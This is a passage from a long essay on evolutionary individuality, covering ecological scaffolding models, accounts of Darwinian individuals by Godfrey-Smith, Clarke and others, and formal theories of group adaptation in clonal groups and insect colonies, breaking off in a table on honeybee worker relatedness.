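Yellow could have persisted simply because the experimenters kept removing communities that had drifted away from it, so the experiment does not show that communities became better at passing on their colour. Rainey predicts that better inheritance would evolve if the selection continued. Suppose only one in ten daughter communities closely resembles its parent. If a mutant red cell interacts with green cells in a way that raises this to one in two, its community will leave many more successful descendants than the others. Selection for a colour would therefore also favour any interaction that makes the colour heritable.

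The 2020 model by Doulcier and colleagues simulates this process with red and blue cells. The target colour is purple, an even mix of the two. The model follows 1,000 groups for 10,000 generations. Each group starts with fifteen cells and grows for a fixed period. The 200 groups furthest from an even mix then die, and daughters of randomly chosen survivors replace them. Mutations can change how fast cells grow and how strongly each colour holds back the other.

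With so few founders, chance alone is a serious obstacle. Even if a parent is half red, about three in ten of its daughters will start with at least twice as many cells of one colour as of the other. Red cells also grow faster at first. When groups died at random, purple groups disappeared in fewer than ten generations. Under selection for purple, most groups were still far too red for the first few dozen generations, and the least red groups survived. The average then slowly returned to an even mix by about generation 7,000.

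By generation 9,000, the groups corrected their colour as they grew. Let φ be the fraction of red cells when a group starts and *G*(φ) the fraction when it is fully grown. Early in the simulation, *G*(φ) was greater than φ for any mixed group. If chance is ignored, a line of groups that started with one red cell in fifteen would be entirely red after about six generations. In the later groups, *G*(φ) was greater than φ when red cells were in the minority and less than φ when they were in the majority, so a group could start too red or too blue and still end up close to purple.

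Two changes made this possible. First, both kinds of cell evolved to grow faster, so they filled their container before each generation ended. The final mix then depended on competition in a crowded container rather than on which colour multiplied faster. Second, blue cells stopped affecting the growth of red cells, while red cells still limited blue cells. The number of red cells settled at a fixed level, and the number of blue cells adjusted to it.

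### When the scaffold is removed

Doulcier and colleagues then stopped selecting for colour and let groups die at random. Groups with the original traits soon became all red or all blue, but the evolved groups stayed close to purple. They did so for the whole simulation with mutation turned off, and for more than 200 generations with it on, although mutations would eventually destroy the correction. Interactions among the cells now maintained the colour that selection from outside had maintained before.

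Rainey cites this result as heredity that survives the removal of the scaffold, but only one part of the scaffold, the selection for purple, was removed. The simulated groups had acquired their own means of inheriting a colour, but they still depended on separate containers for their boundaries and on an outside process to divide them on schedule.

In a later paper, *Stability of ecologically scaffolded traits during evolutionary transitions in individuality*, Doulcier, Takacs and colleagues (2024) study when an imposed trait will last, which they call an unresolved problem for the theory. They show that scaffolding alone is not enough to make it last. In their model, cells live in patches that hold a limited amount of food. After each meal a cell either divides or leaves for an empty patch. When the food runs out, any remaining cells die and the patch refills.

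If each cell has a fixed probability of leaving its patch, the best probability depends on how much food the patch holds. Selection in small patches changes this probability, but it changes back once the patches return to their original size. A lasting change is possible if a cell's behaviour can depend on whether it is alone. A group is most productive when a lone cell always divides and a cell with company always leaves, because the group then uses all its food and sends out as many founders as possible. In patches with 100 units of food, this coordination is stable once it exists, but it cannot evolve gradually, because partly coordinated cells do worse than both uncoordinated and fully coordinated ones. In patches with 20 units, it can evolve gradually, so a long enough period in small patches produces coordination that remains when the patches become large again.

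For a trait to outlast its scaffold in this model, three conditions must hold:

- Without the scaffold, both the old and the new form of the trait are stable.
- With the scaffold, the old form is unstable.
- The scaffold lasts long enough for the population to get past the barrier between them.

When the model included patches ranging from poor to rich, coordination evolved in the poorer ones, then spread to the rich ones and displaced the uncoordinated cells there. This suggests that a few places that favour coordination might be enough to start a transition.

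However, a coordinated group in the model contains only one or two cells at a time, or about four in a more relaxed version, and the effect tends to disappear as groups get larger. The patches are also permanent, and only the amount of food in them changes. *Individuality Through Ecology* suggests that groups might come to depend less on a structure supplied from outside if cells altered their environment and so built the scaffold themselves.

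None of the bacterial experiments showed that groups keep reproducing once the vials or wells are taken away. The closest evidence comes from the single-celled green alga *Chlamydomonas reinhardtii*. *De novo origins of multicellularity in response to predation* describes five populations that evolved alongside a predator. After about 750 generations, two of them had formed multicellular clusters, and these strains stayed multicellular during four years without the predator. *Experimental snowball earth viscosity drives the evolution of motile multicellularity* reports that algae that had evolved in a thickened liquid formed swimming groups that produced many-celled offspring, and still did so after 70 generations in ordinary liquid. In both cases groups reproduced after the original pressure had gone, but neither the predator nor the thick liquid had imposed a cycle of births and deaths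 on groups. These results therefore support the view that group reproduction can begin without a scaffold at least as much as they support scaffolding.

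## What makes a collective a Darwinian individual

To decide which collectives are Darwinian individuals, we need an account of what it takes for a collective to reproduce. Suppose a herd of buffalo grows and then splits in two. *Reproduction and Individuality* (Godfrey-Smith 2009) points out that it is hard to defend the claim that only the buffalo have reproduced, and not the herd, even though it seems obvious. A human being also consists of things that reproduce, so the same reasoning would imply that nobody has children and that cells merely divide and arrange themselves into new people. The bacterial mats and algal clusters of the laboratory experiments lie somewhere between the herd and the human.

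Biologists estimate fitness by counting offspring, so their estimates depend on what they count as an individual. This is hard to decide for aphids, because the females clone themselves all summer and mate only at the end of the season. The ecologist Daniel Janzen argued in 1977 that all the insects descended from one fertilised egg are scattered parts of a single individual. Clarke (2013), in *The Multiple Realizability of Biological Individuals*, imagines a clone in which every insect starts the summer with one version of a gene. By autumn, selection among the insects has left only 20 per cent of them with that version. A biologist who counted clones instead of insects would expect the next year's clones to carry mostly the old version, and would probably be wrong.

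### Growth and reproduction

Janzen's rule makes genetic novelty the mark of a new individual. An aspen grove would count as one individual, since its trees all grow from a shared root system. The philosopher John Dupré reports in *Ellen Clarke's The Units of Life* (2026) that Pando, a grove in Utah, covers some 43 hectares and may have begun with a single tree 80,000 years ago. A clone of dandelions would also count as one individual, "a very large tree with no investment in trunk".

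The rule fails for bacteria. Janzen would have to say that a bacterium that divides without mutating has grown, not reproduced. Yet when one strain in a dish tolerates a toxin and another does not, the first spreads by natural selection.

It also assumes that the cells of one organism are genetically identical, which is only roughly true. A human cell contains about 6 × 10⁹ letters of DNA, and each has about a 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ chance of changing when the cell divides, so each division introduces about 1.8 mutations. Godfrey-Smith estimates that two cells that are each 40 divisions away from a common ancestor will differ by about 144 mutations. In an old oak, branches that separated centuries ago make their pollen from cells that have been diverging ever since. The Pinot meunier grape differs from Pinot noir by a mutation in one layer of its growing tips, and growers have preserved this mixture of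 cells for hundreds of years by taking cuttings. A cell from the mutated layer in a French vine is more closely related to its counterpart in New Zealand than to cells in the adjacent layer of its own vine.

Godfrey-Smith therefore proposes a looser test. We must be able to tell which individual came from which, and roughly where one ends and the next begins, but parent and offspring may be genetically identical and may even stay attached. Suppose a strawberry's runners produce plants that differ from one another, some of these plants make more runners than others, and their offshoots resemble them. Natural selection can then act on the plants, whether we call the process reproduction or growth.

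In *Individuals*, Godfrey-Smith distinguishes three kinds of things that reproduce in this broad sense, mainly by where the machinery of reproduction lies. A simple reproducer, such as a bacterium, contains its own machinery. A collective reproducer, such as a human body, has parts that can themselves reproduce. A scaffolded reproducer, such as a virus, depends on machinery outside itself. The virus has to enter a cell, which then copies the virus's genes and makes its protein coat. Genes are also scaffolded reproducers, since cells copy them, as computers copy an AI model. The boundaries are not sharp. A complex cell is mostly a simple reproducer, but it is partly a collective reproducer because its mitochondria still have some ability to multiply on their own.

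Griesemer prefers a stricter definition, on which offspring must contain some of their parent's material and must develop before they can reproduce. HIV is a problem for this view. An infected cell builds the new virus particles from its own materials, so the offspring need not contain any of the parent's, yet HIV clearly evolves. According to Prieto, in *Individuality and Selection Redux*, Griesemer replies that such viruses do have material overlap and do develop. Even if that is right, they can evolve because small differences between virus particles reliably reappear in their offspring, and Lewontin's conditions require no more than that.

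### Three marks of a collective that reproduces

Godfrey-Smith scores collective reproducers 0, 1/2 or 1 on each of three features. The first is the bottleneck. A body that starts from one cell has to be rebuilt entirely, so a single early mutation can change all of it. Starting from more cells makes the renewal less complete. An aspen shoot, for instance, grows from a many-celled piece of root, though that piece is still much smaller than the tree it will become.

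A bottleneck alone doesn't make a collective a Darwinian individual, because the collective must also be able to multiply. Most of an insect's cells may die when it changes from larva to adult, but each larva can give rise to only one adult. Without multiplication, fitness could differ only if some individuals left no descendants, so the population would keep shrinking for as long as those differences continued.

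The second feature is reproductive specialisation, as in a mammal, where only a few cells can give rise to offspring. The third is integration, meaning the general division of labour, how much the parts depend on one another, and whether the collective maintains a boundary with its surroundings.

Humans score high on all three, and a buffalo herd scores low on all three. Other organisms have uneven scores:

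- Oaks start from one cell but have much less reproductive specialisation than animals, because every branch can produce flowers.
- *Volvox carteri*, a green alga that forms swimming colonies, starts from one cell and has separate reproductive cells, but it is less integrated than an animal.
- Slime moulds form when many amoebas gather, so they have no narrow bottleneck, though only some of the cells become spores.

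A honeybee colony scores high on specialisation and integration, but its bottleneck is hard to score. Thousands of workers leave with a swarm, so the number of bees hardly drops. But those workers die within weeks or months and the queen's offspring replace them, so almost every later member of the colony descends from one bee and the males she mated with. The bottleneck is therefore fairly narrow when judged by ancestry instead of headcount.

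Selection can act even on collectives with low scores. If buffalo herds differed in ways that affected how often they split, and daughter herds inherited those differences, herds would evolve to some extent. Godfrey-Smith considers such populations marginal, because they can change under selection but are unlikely to produce anything as complex as an eye. In the clearest populations, complicated adaptations can build up over many generations. Daniel Dennett, reviewing the 2009 book in *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection* (2011), approves of giving marginal cases this much attention. He compares them to the therapsids, which were intermediate between reptiles and mammals and just as real as either.

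*Bivalent Selection and Graded Darwinian Individuality* argues that collectives such as herds can be individuals to different degrees and still be counted in whole numbers, because something can be a poor example of an individual and still be fully a member of a population.

### What the members lose

As a collective's scores rise, its members lose much of their ability to evolve independently. Godfrey-Smith calls this loss de-Darwinization. The cells of a human body still vary, divide and pass on their traits, so they are still Darwinian individuals, but selection among them now has very little effect.

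When an organism develops from a single cell, there is little variation among its cells for selection to act on. A germ line also weakens the connection between a cell's qualities and its long-run success. Whether a cell joins the germ line depends largely on its position in the early embryo, so a vigorous liver cell has no better chance of contributing to the next generation than a feeble one.

Cancer shows that cells in a body keep much of their capacity to evolve by natural selection. A tumour evolves inside the body, sometimes very effectively, but normally dies with its host. Clarke therefore treats most cancers as evolutionary dead ends, but makes an exception for those that can spread from one body to another, such as devil facial tumour disease in Tasmanian devils. The cells of this cancer have escaped the limits that a body places on its members and now form their own lineage.

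Dennett thinks de-Darwinization is one of the best ideas in Godfrey-Smith's book because it shows what complex cells, bodies and insect colonies have in common. But he finds an inconsistency in how Godfrey-Smith describes it. Godfrey-Smith warns biologists against treating genes as agents with plans, yet writes that the higher level "suppressed" the activities of the lower one, and approves of describing transitions as an alignment of "reproductive interests". The inconsistency is real but matters little, because we can describe everything a liver cell loses in terms of variation, inheritance and numbers of descendants, without supposing that the cell wanted any of it.

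### Confining selection to one level

Bottlenecks and germ lines both reduce selection among the members of a collective. Clarke concludes that this effect matters, not the particular means of achieving it. Insects, molluscs and owls have eyes with very different structures that do the same job, and lineages may likewise have evolved different ways to keep their parts from competing. *The Multiple Realizability of Biological Individuals* defines a policing mechanism as any mechanism that limits selection within an object. Based on Lewontin's conditions, one could work by making the parts more alike, preventing their differences from affecting how much they reproduce, or preventing them from passing those differences on. Besides bottlenecks and germ lines, Clarke's examples include the egg-eating of honeybee workers, the self-destruction of mutated cells, and the inheritance of mitochondria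 from only one parent.

Policing alone does not make a collective a Darwinian individual. A human muscle cell has hardly any conflict among its parts, but nobody studying human evolution needs to count muscle cells. The cell cannot take part in selection at its own level, because the body has removed that ability. Clarke therefore adds demarcation mechanisms, which increase or maintain an object's capacity to undergo selection against others of its kind. Examples include sex, which makes offspring differ from one another, physical boundaries, and aggression between insect colonies, which discourages bees or ants from moving to a neighbouring nest.

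Immune reactions can also limit cheating within a collective. *Botryllus schlosseri*, a small marine animal, grows in colonies that spread over rocks and often meet. Two colonies may then join their blood vessels and become one, or they may destroy the connection and form a barrier of scar tissue. Biologists think that rejection protects a colony from cheats that would produce more than their share of the joint offspring.

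Clarke defines biological individuals as all and only the objects that have both policing and demarcation mechanisms. A plant with no germ line and no one-cell stage could therefore be a good individual, provided other mechanisms had the same effects. An ecosystem or the whole biosphere might have adequate policing, but it would probably not qualify because it doesn't belong to a population of similar things that multiply, and so lacks demarcation.

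Clarke leaves open whether the mechanisms have to be part of the individual. Early in a transition, mechanisms in the environment may be enough if they are stable enough for their effects to be heritable. If so, a bacterial mat on a reed could be an individual to a small degree, because the gaps between the reeds keep mats apart.

Clarke's 2025 book, *The Units of Life*, develops this account around evolutionary potential, which Dupré explains as the capacity to found a new evolving lineage. A "Goldilocks" individual has perfect policing and demarcation, and sexually reproducing animals sometimes come close. Most things fall short, so their potential is a matter of degree. Pando's first few trees were parts of one individual. As roots decayed and mutations accumulated, separate parts of the grove gradually gained evolutionary potential of their own. Clarke thinks there is no exact moment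 when one individual became many. Researchers have to decide how much error they can tolerate when they treat the grove as a unit.

Dupré objects that concepts of this sort exist partly to let us count things, and that counting achieves little if we can choose the answer. Dupré would prefer to describe organisms as processes, like rivers. A river has no exact number of tributaries until someone decides how large a stream must be to qualify.

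This is a good objection to treating Pando as a thing with a definite beginning and end, but it does not affect the biology much. A researcher can measure selection among trees and among groves in the same model. Clarke points out that if one level has to be left out, the error is smaller when it is the level with less capacity for selection. That is a reason to choose one count over another, even if the boundary between them is vague.

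### Cooperation and conflict

In 2009, David Queller and Joan Strassmann proposed defining organisms by how their parts behave towards one another. Their scheme has two axes, the amount of cooperation among the parts and the amount of conflict. An organism is a unit with high cooperation and very low conflict, a condition they call "near-unanimous design".

Cooperation and conflict need separate axes because a group can lack conflict without cooperating. Pebbles on a beach have no conflict, and neighbouring clones of a plant may have little, but this doesn't make them work together. Members of a group can also cooperate extensively while competing over who reproduces. In many insect societies, workers raise the queen's brood but also try to lay their own eggs. Honeybee colonies are much closer to the organism corner, where cooperation is high and conflict is low, because worker policing has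 made successful egg-laying by workers rare.

Clarke notes that Queller and Strassmann regard bottlenecks and genetic uniformity as inessential, though these features may explain how particular lineages became organisms. Their scheme can therefore handle unlike partners more easily than Godfrey-Smith's three scores can. Clarke objects that it still does not require demarcation. The parts of a muscle cell cooperate well and rarely conflict, so the cell seems to qualify as an organism. One could exclude it by reserving the word "organism" for the largest unit that meets the standard, here the whole body. But that excludes the cell only because it belongs to a larger unit that qualifies, and does not explain why selection acts on bodies and not on muscle cells.

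Cooperation and conflict are also harder to measure than the number of cells at the start of a life cycle. A trait that helps a partner may be a by-product of something else, and successful policing may hide conflict. In a colony where no worker lays eggs, the workers might still have strong incentives to lay but face equally strong enforcement.

### Groups without a bottleneck

Bacteria often live in biofilms, communities attached to a surface and surrounded by slime that the cells secrete. A biofilm may contain many species. The philosophers Marc Ereshefsky and Makmiller Pedroso argued in 2015 that some of these communities are good candidates for evolutionary individuals. Their members divide labour and coordinate through chemical signals, the slime holds them together, and the communities have traits that seem useful and heritable. Yet they have no bottleneck and no significant reproductive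 specialisation, and they do not form a single line of descent, because cells from different sources can join to start a new biofilm.

If these communities are individuals, the usual reproductive criteria must be too narrow, perhaps because biologists developed them with animals and plants in mind. Ereshefsky and Pedroso draw on the philosopher David Hull's idea of an interactor, which Prieto quotes as something that "interacts as a cohesive whole with its environment" and so affects which genes are copied. A biofilm can do this without ever producing a daughter biofilm, as long as its cells do better or worse together and the cells that leave it carry their genes elsewhere.

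Clarke replied in 2016 that the argument assumes too much about adaptation. The slime protects the community, but it also protects the cells that make it and their close relatives, so selection among cells might fully explain it. Clarke adds, in a passage Prieto quotes, that people who deny that biofilms are individuals are unlikely to accept that biofilms have adaptations. Appealing to adaptations therefore cannot settle the dispute, because the two sides will disagree about whether the slime is an adaptation of the biofilm.

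Better evidence would show that whole biofilms differ in their success and that later biofilms inherit the differences. Such inheritance is possible in principle. In the simulation by Doulcier and colleagues, communities of red and blue cells evolved to inherit their colour even though each began with fifteen cells rather than one. But each community had its own container and a single parent. A natural biofilm that draws its cells from several others has neither, and it is hard to see why it would resemble one of them more than another. Ereshefsky and Pedroso make a good case that biofilms are integrated, but their argument that selection acts on them as wholes is weaker.

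### Whether a unit of selection must be an individual

Most writers in this debate assume that anything selection acts on must be an individual of some kind. Hull stated the assumption openly, writing that individuality is "inherent in selection processes, not incidental to them". Prieto challenges it in a manuscript posted in February 2026.

Prieto starts from a general definition of an individual, based on three properties that come in degrees. Unity means the parts hold together within some boundary. Identity means the thing is distinct from others and remains the same thing over time. Autonomy means it exists in its own right and not merely as a part or aspect of something else. Prieto then asks how much of each property a thing would need to fill each of the main roles that philosophers have assigned to units of selection.

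A replicator, which is anything that gets copied, needs identity because its structure has to persist. It needs neither unity nor autonomy, since it can be a stretch of DNA with vague ends inside a larger molecule. An interactor needs only enough unity for its members to affect one another's fitness. It may be short-lived, and its members may change from day to day. Some philosophers also recognise patterns that reassemble in every generation without descending from a parent pattern, such as an animal together with the gut microbes it picks up from its surroundings. These patterns hardly need identity, unity or autonomy.

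The honeybee's sting shows how hard it can be to tell which individual an adaptation belongs to. The sting is an elaborate organ with venom glands, muscles and its own cluster of nerve cells, and it keeps pumping venom after tearing loose from the bee, which dies. Kin selection explains the sting as an adaptation of the bee, but the equivalent group selection explanation makes it an adaptation of the colony. Prieto concludes that a thing needs only fairly low degrees of unity, identity and autonomy to have an adaptation.

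The only role that requires a lot of all three is Okasha's agent, a thing whose many traits all serve one goal, a condition called unity of purpose. The other roles require so little that, in Prieto's view, knowing how much individuality something has reveals little about its part in evolution. Prieto adds that Godfrey-Smith and Clarke use "individual" for what is really a capacity to evolve by natural selection, and that "unit" would be more accurate.

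Some of this dispute is about words. Godfrey-Smith already says that the relevant sense of "individual" is a relaxed one, which is close to what Prieto calls a unit. Prieto's argument is weakest on identity. Prieto says that Lewontin's conditions require almost no identity, but to say that one thing left more offspring than another, we must be able to tell the two apart and know which offspring belong to each. Prieto relies here on work arguing that ecosystems can evolve as clusters of properties without being individuals, which is a much less familiar kind of selection than the kind that acts on bacteria or bees.

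The part of the argument about autonomy and unity is more convincing. Genes are under selection without being wholes that exist in their own right, and so are loose groups whose members affect one another's fitness. Passing Lewontin's test therefore shows that a collective can evolve, but not that it is well integrated or that its parts serve a common end.

### Five cases compared

The table applies the five accounts to the same cases. Godfrey-Smith discusses all of these cases and Clarke discusses most, but several of the other entries are inferences from the accounts' criteria rather than published verdicts.

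| Case | Godfrey-Smith: marks of reproduction | Clarke: selection confined to one level | Queller and Strassmann: cooperation without conflict | Ereshefsky and Pedroso: cohesive interaction | Prieto: possible unit of selection? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honeybee colony | Yes, to a high degree | Yes, to a high degree | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Buffalo herd | Marginal at best | Barely, if at all | No | Probably not | Yes, if herds inherit differences |
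| Aspen grove | Partly one, partly many | One at first, many later | Unclear | Perhaps, while the roots connect | Yes, as are its trees |
| Animal with gut microbes from outside | No, though it may be an organism | No | Depends on the conflict | Perhaps | Yes, as a recurring pattern |
| Mitochondrion | Only partly | No longer | Part of a larger organism | Part of a larger unit | Yes, as something copied |

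The honeybee colony counts as an individual on all of these accounts, but for different reasons. Godfrey-Smith gives most weight to its reproductive specialisation, and Queller and Strassmann to its low level of actual conflict. Clarke would point to worker policing within the colony and aggression between colonies. The herd is a poor candidate on almost every account. On Prieto's view, it could still be a unit of selection without being much of an individual, but only if herds passed on their differences, and a herd whose members come and go will pass on very little.

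The widest disagreement is over animals and their gut microbes. Elephants need bacteria to digest their food, and some philosophers conclude that the organism is the elephant and its bacteria together. Godfrey-Smith is willing to accept this if an organism is a system that uses energy to maintain itself. But a calf acquires many of its microbes from its surroundings, so the combination does not reproduce as a unit. Its members belong to separate lines of descent that meet again in each generation. On this view, the elephant with its microbes may be an organism without being a Darwinian individual, whereas viruses are Darwinian individuals that arguably aren't organisms.

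Partners do reproduce as a unit when they are inherited together. Aphid mothers, for example, pass their young *Buchnera*, a bacterium that helps aphids live on plant sap. Clarke adds that strains of *Buchnera* differ in how they affect an aphid's chances of reproducing. Selection can therefore act on genetically identical aphids that carry different strains, which is another reason to count each aphid, rather than the whole clone, as an individual.

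Anyone who counts an elephant's bacteria as part of the organism has to explain where the organism stops. If dependence is enough, even between partners that live apart, then humans might form one organism with the plants that produce their oxygen. Godfrey-Smith suggests that the more distant partners are, the less they matter to an organism's metabolism, so the boundary is gradual. Some philosophers draw a sharper boundary by including only what the immune system tolerates. Either boundary may differ from the one around the things that reproduce together.

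Mitochondria have gone through the opposite change. Most of their genes have moved to the cell's nucleus, and they can no longer live outside the cell. Clarke says that they have lost their individuality, which seems slightly too strong for an account on which individuality comes in degrees, because mitochondria keep a little of their ancestors' ability to evolve at the expense of the cell around them. They multiply and die independently of cell division, and when a cell divides they are thought to pass to the daughter cells more or less at random. A variant that copies itself faster can spread within a cell even if it supplies less energy. Inheritance from one parent keeps the two parents' mitochondria from competing in the same embryo, but new mutants can still compete with their neighbours.

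## When a collective has evolutionary interests

As mitochondria show, a part and its whole can have different evolutionary interests even when neither could live alone. Anything that reproduces has such interests in a weak sense, because some changes would help it leave more offspring. A buffalo herd would leave more daughter herds if it split more often, but none of its traits may have evolved to make it split. To judge whether a collective's interests have any influence, we need to know whether its members' traits evolved because they helped the collective reproduce, and what happens when the members' interests differ from the collective's.

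### A fast herd and a herd of fast deer

George Williams warned in 1966 that a trait can benefit a group without being a group adaptation. A herd of fast deer may lose few members to wolves, but the deer are fast because fast deer outlived slow ones, and the herd's safety is a side effect. Okasha and Paternotte (2012) explain Williams's distinction in *Group Adaptation, Formal Darwinism and Contextual Analysis*, where a group adaptation is a feature that evolved because it benefits the group. If deer had evolved to take turns keeping watch because herds with lookouts left more daughter herds, the watching would be a group adaptation.

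The Price equation's between-group term is positive in both cases, so it doesn't separate them. Okasha and Paternotte prefer a method called contextual analysis, which treats an individual's fitness as a sum:

fitness = constant + β₁ × own trait + β₂ × group average of the trait

Here β₂ measures how much the group affects an individual's fitness, given the individual's own trait. If two equally fast deer survive equally well, one in a fast herd and the other in a slow herd, β₂ is zero.

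The two groups of cells from the Price equation example show the difference. Cooperating reduced a cell's offspring by 0.5, and a group of only cooperators gave each member 2 extra, so β₁ is -0.5 and β₂ is 2. Now suppose that 80 per cent of one deer herd and 20 per cent of another are fast, and that in either herd a fast deer leaves 2.5 offspring and a slow one 2. Then β₁ is 0.5 and β₂ is 0. Contextual analysis multiplies β₁ by the variance among all individuals (0.25 in both examples) and β₂ by the variance between groups (0.09 in both).

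| Part of the change | Cooperating cells | Fast deer |
|---|---|---|
| Price equation: between groups | 0.135 | 0.045 |
| Price equation: within groups | -0.08 | 0.08 |
| Contextual analysis: effect of the group | 0.18 | 0 |
| Contextual analysis: effect of the individual's own trait | -0.125 | 0.125 |
| Total by either method | 0.055 | 0.125 |

Both methods are arithmetically correct, but only contextual analysis does not attribute the effects of individual deer's speed to the herd. Contextual analysis fails when all the members of each group are identical, because each deer's speed then equals its herd's average. This limitation matters because biologists have made the strongest case for group adaptation in such groups.

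### Unity of purpose

Biologists often describe evolved things as agents. A botanist may treat a cactus's spines as a strategy for surviving hungry animals, for example, even though a cactus doesn't think. Okasha argued in the 2018 book *Agents and Goals in Evolution* that such descriptions are appropriate only when the thing has unity of purpose. For an organism, this means that its traits must have evolved through their "contributions to a single overall goal", namely the organism's fitness (quoted in Wilson's review, which has the same title as the book).

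Some flowering plants fail this test in one respect. Genes in their mitochondria stop them from making pollen. This helps these genes because mitochondria usually pass to the next generation through seeds. Male sterility therefore makes sense as a goal of the genes but not of the plant. Okasha thinks groups fail more often, because their members' selfish interests divide them, and he would treat a group as an agent only when it closely resembles an organism.

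Wilson objects that a strict reading of the condition would disqualify almost every organism, since most contain some genes that spread at the expense of others. Okasha allows a little disunity. Wilson replies that if unity comes in degrees, the condition gives no exact point at which to stop attributing goals to the organism and start attributing them to its genes. Humans also have divided aims and are still agents. Wilson seems right, and the condition works better as a scale than as a pass-or-fail test. A collective may also be united with respect to one trait and divided with respect to another.

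Shared fitness can also help determine what belongs to an individual. According to the account in *Two kinds of evolutionary individuals*, a microbe that helps its host's body function but gains no fitness from living there does not form an evolutionary individual with the host.

Gardner (2019), in *The agent concept is a scientific tool*, criticises Okasha for asking how well agency describes organisms instead of what biologists use the concept for. Physicists make better predictions by assuming point masses, which do not exist. Biologists similarly need an agent with a goal to work out the best value of a trait. They can then test that value against real animals without believing that any animal has reached it. The choice of agent matters when the best value for an individual differs from the best value for its group.

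In a clonal group, whose members are genetically identical, the two values are the same. Okasha would still call running speed in a clonal herd of deer an adaptation of the individual deer, because the trait isn't social. Gardner considers it valid to describe the trait as an adaptation of either the deer or the herd, since both descriptions give the same predictions. A white blood cell that engulfs a bacterium can likewise be described as an agent in its own right or as part of the body's response to infection.

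Gardner's standard is good enough for predicting what will evolve, but not for answering Williams's question of why a trait evolved, because different histories can lead to the same best value of the trait. The disagreement matters less for evolutionary interests because nothing in a clonal group can benefit a member's genes at the expense of the group's.

### The group as a maximising agent

Gardner's view of clonal groups rests on a proof in *Capturing the superorganism* (2009), where Gardner and Grafen worked out when natural selection changes groups as though each were trying to maximise its reproductive success. They wrote down two separate pieces of mathematics and looked for links between them.

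Gardner and Grafen combine the Price equation, which describes changes in gene frequency, with a model from economics that consists of an agent, a set of strategies open to it and a function that scores each strategy. They treat the group as the agent, the traits it could have as the strategies, and its expected reproductive success as the score. This defines a goal for the group without implying that groups choose anything or have reached the highest score.

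The links depend on removing selection within groups. The expected change in a gene's frequency is then just the covariance between a group's relative fitness and the frequency of the gene in that group. If all groups are equally fit, the covariance is zero and no gene is expected to change, whether the groups are all as good as possible or all equally poor. If a new kind of group appears at a low frequency *q*, its frequency changes by

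*q*(1 − *q*)(*w*new − *w*old)

where *w*new and *w*old are the fitnesses of the new and old kinds. When the old groups are already as good as possible, the last bracket cannot be positive, so the new kind cannot spread. When they fall short, some better kind would spread if it appeared. Together these results imply that if no gene is changing and no new kind could spread, every group must be at its best.

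In clonal groups all six links hold, because selection within the group has no genetic differences to act on. Gardner and Grafen also considered groups whose members differ genetically but have equal chances of reproducing, where two links fail. A better group might need a particular mixture of types, and rare mutants of the right types may never meet in one group, so a population can get stuck below its best. When members differ both genetically and in their chances of reproducing, none of the links is guaranteed, because a group's success no longer predicts which genes will spread.

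Okasha and Paternotte accept the general approach but show that the ranking of clonal groups above the others depends on whether we count genes that could arise but do not yet exist. In their example, groups of four have the genotypes AAAA, BBBB or AABB, members of the same group reproduce equally, and the mixed groups do best. With equal numbers of the two uniform kinds, neither gene changes in frequency, although some groups are fitter than others. This contradicts one of the links unless we also count potential genes. But counting them creates a problem for clones, because if some members of a clone receive more help than others, a neutral mutation that happened to arise in the favoured members would spread even when every group was at its best.

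Theorists also disagree about how much selection within groups is compatible with group adaptation. Gardner and Grafen's theory allows none, though they accept that a negligible amount is harmless in practice. According to Clarke's *Adaptation, multilevel selection and organismality*, Elliott Sober and David Sloan Wilson require only that selection between groups outweigh selection within them. Cooperation in the example of the two groups of cells is a group adaptation by their standard, because selection between groups (0.135) is stronger than selection within them (0.08). It isn't one by Gardner and Grafen's standard, because defectors still gain at their neighbours' expense in every group.

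The two sides consequently disagree about policing. Sober and Wilson count policing as a group adaptation when it reduces the fitness of the individual doing it but spreads because it helps the group. Gardner and Grafen reply that a group cannot have adaptations until something has suppressed its internal conflicts, so policing must come first. They explain egg-eating in honeybees by the interests of the individual worker. Clarke points out that policing has to come first only if one accepts Gardner and Grafen's definition. Sober and Wilson's weaker standard is useful for studying a transition in progress. But it allows nearly half of the selection on a trait to work against the group, so a trait that meets it is poor evidence that the members share the group's interests.

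### Colonies with queens and workers

The 2009 proof treated all members of a group as interchangeable, so it did not cover the insect colonies that inspired the word "superorganism" (a group with adaptations of its own). *A formal theory of group-level adaptation for obligate eusociality* (Twyman and Gardner, 2026) extends the proof to colonies with one queen and many workers that never reproduce. Every gene in the next generation comes through a queen, so there is no selection within colonies, even though the workers may differ genetically from their queen and from one another.

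The table compares the original results with the new one. A group is "at its best" when it has the highest reproductive success its possible traits allow.

| Link | Clonal groups | Equal chances of reproducing | No restriction | One queen, sterile workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I. If every group is at its best, no gene is expected to change in frequency | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| II. If every group is at its best, no rare newcomer is favoured | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
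| III. If all groups fall equally short, no gene is expected to change | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| IV. If all groups fall equally short, some rare newcomer would be favoured | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| V. If groups differ in success, each gene changes by its covariance with that success | Yes | Yes | No | Yes, if queen and workers are related |
| VI. If no gene is changing and no newcomer would be favoured, every group is at its best | Yes | No | No | Yes |

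Link IV holds for the colonies partly because Twyman and Gardner introduce newcomers as complete colonies, which might migrate from elsewhere, rather than as single mutants that would have to find one another. They suggest that introducing newcomers as complete groups would also make the link hold for the groups whose members have equal chances of reproducing.

Twyman and Gardner consider three ways genes could control what a colony does. Under queen control, only the queen's genes affect it, so the workers are in effect extensions of her body. All six links hold, but this is hardly new, because the colony behaves like one organism. They include this case to explore the logic and do not regard it as realistic.

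Under worker control, only the workers' genes affect the trait. A gene that makes workers build a better nest helps the colony raise more young, but it spreads only if the queen tends to carry it too, since her eggs are its only way into the next generation. The response to selection is therefore proportional to the relatedness between queen and workers. If relatedness is zero, link V still holds trivially, because it correctly predicts no response. Under shared control, selection acts directly on the queen's genes and, in proportion to relatedness, on the workers' genes.

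Low relatedness thus slows selection on the workers' contribution but does not make selection favour traits that harm the colony. Permanent castes seem to have evolved only in colonies whose queens mated with one male. Twyman and Gardner's result helps explain why queens in many of these species could later mate with several. The extra sperm lets a queen produce a larger workforce, and the colony can still evolve as a unit.

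The proof holds only under strict conditions. If workers lay eggs or a colony has several breeding queens, selection within the colony returns and all six links fail. Full control of reproduction by one queen is known only from some stingless bees and some ants. The model also leaves out the difference between males and females, although many of the conflicts in real colonies are about males.

### What a honeybee worker's genes favour

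Male bees develop from unfertilised eggs, so they inherit genes only from their mother. This affects how closely a worker is related to each male the colony might raise.

| Male | Calculation | Worker's relatedness |
|---|---|---|
| Its own son | Half of its genes pass to the son | 0.5 |
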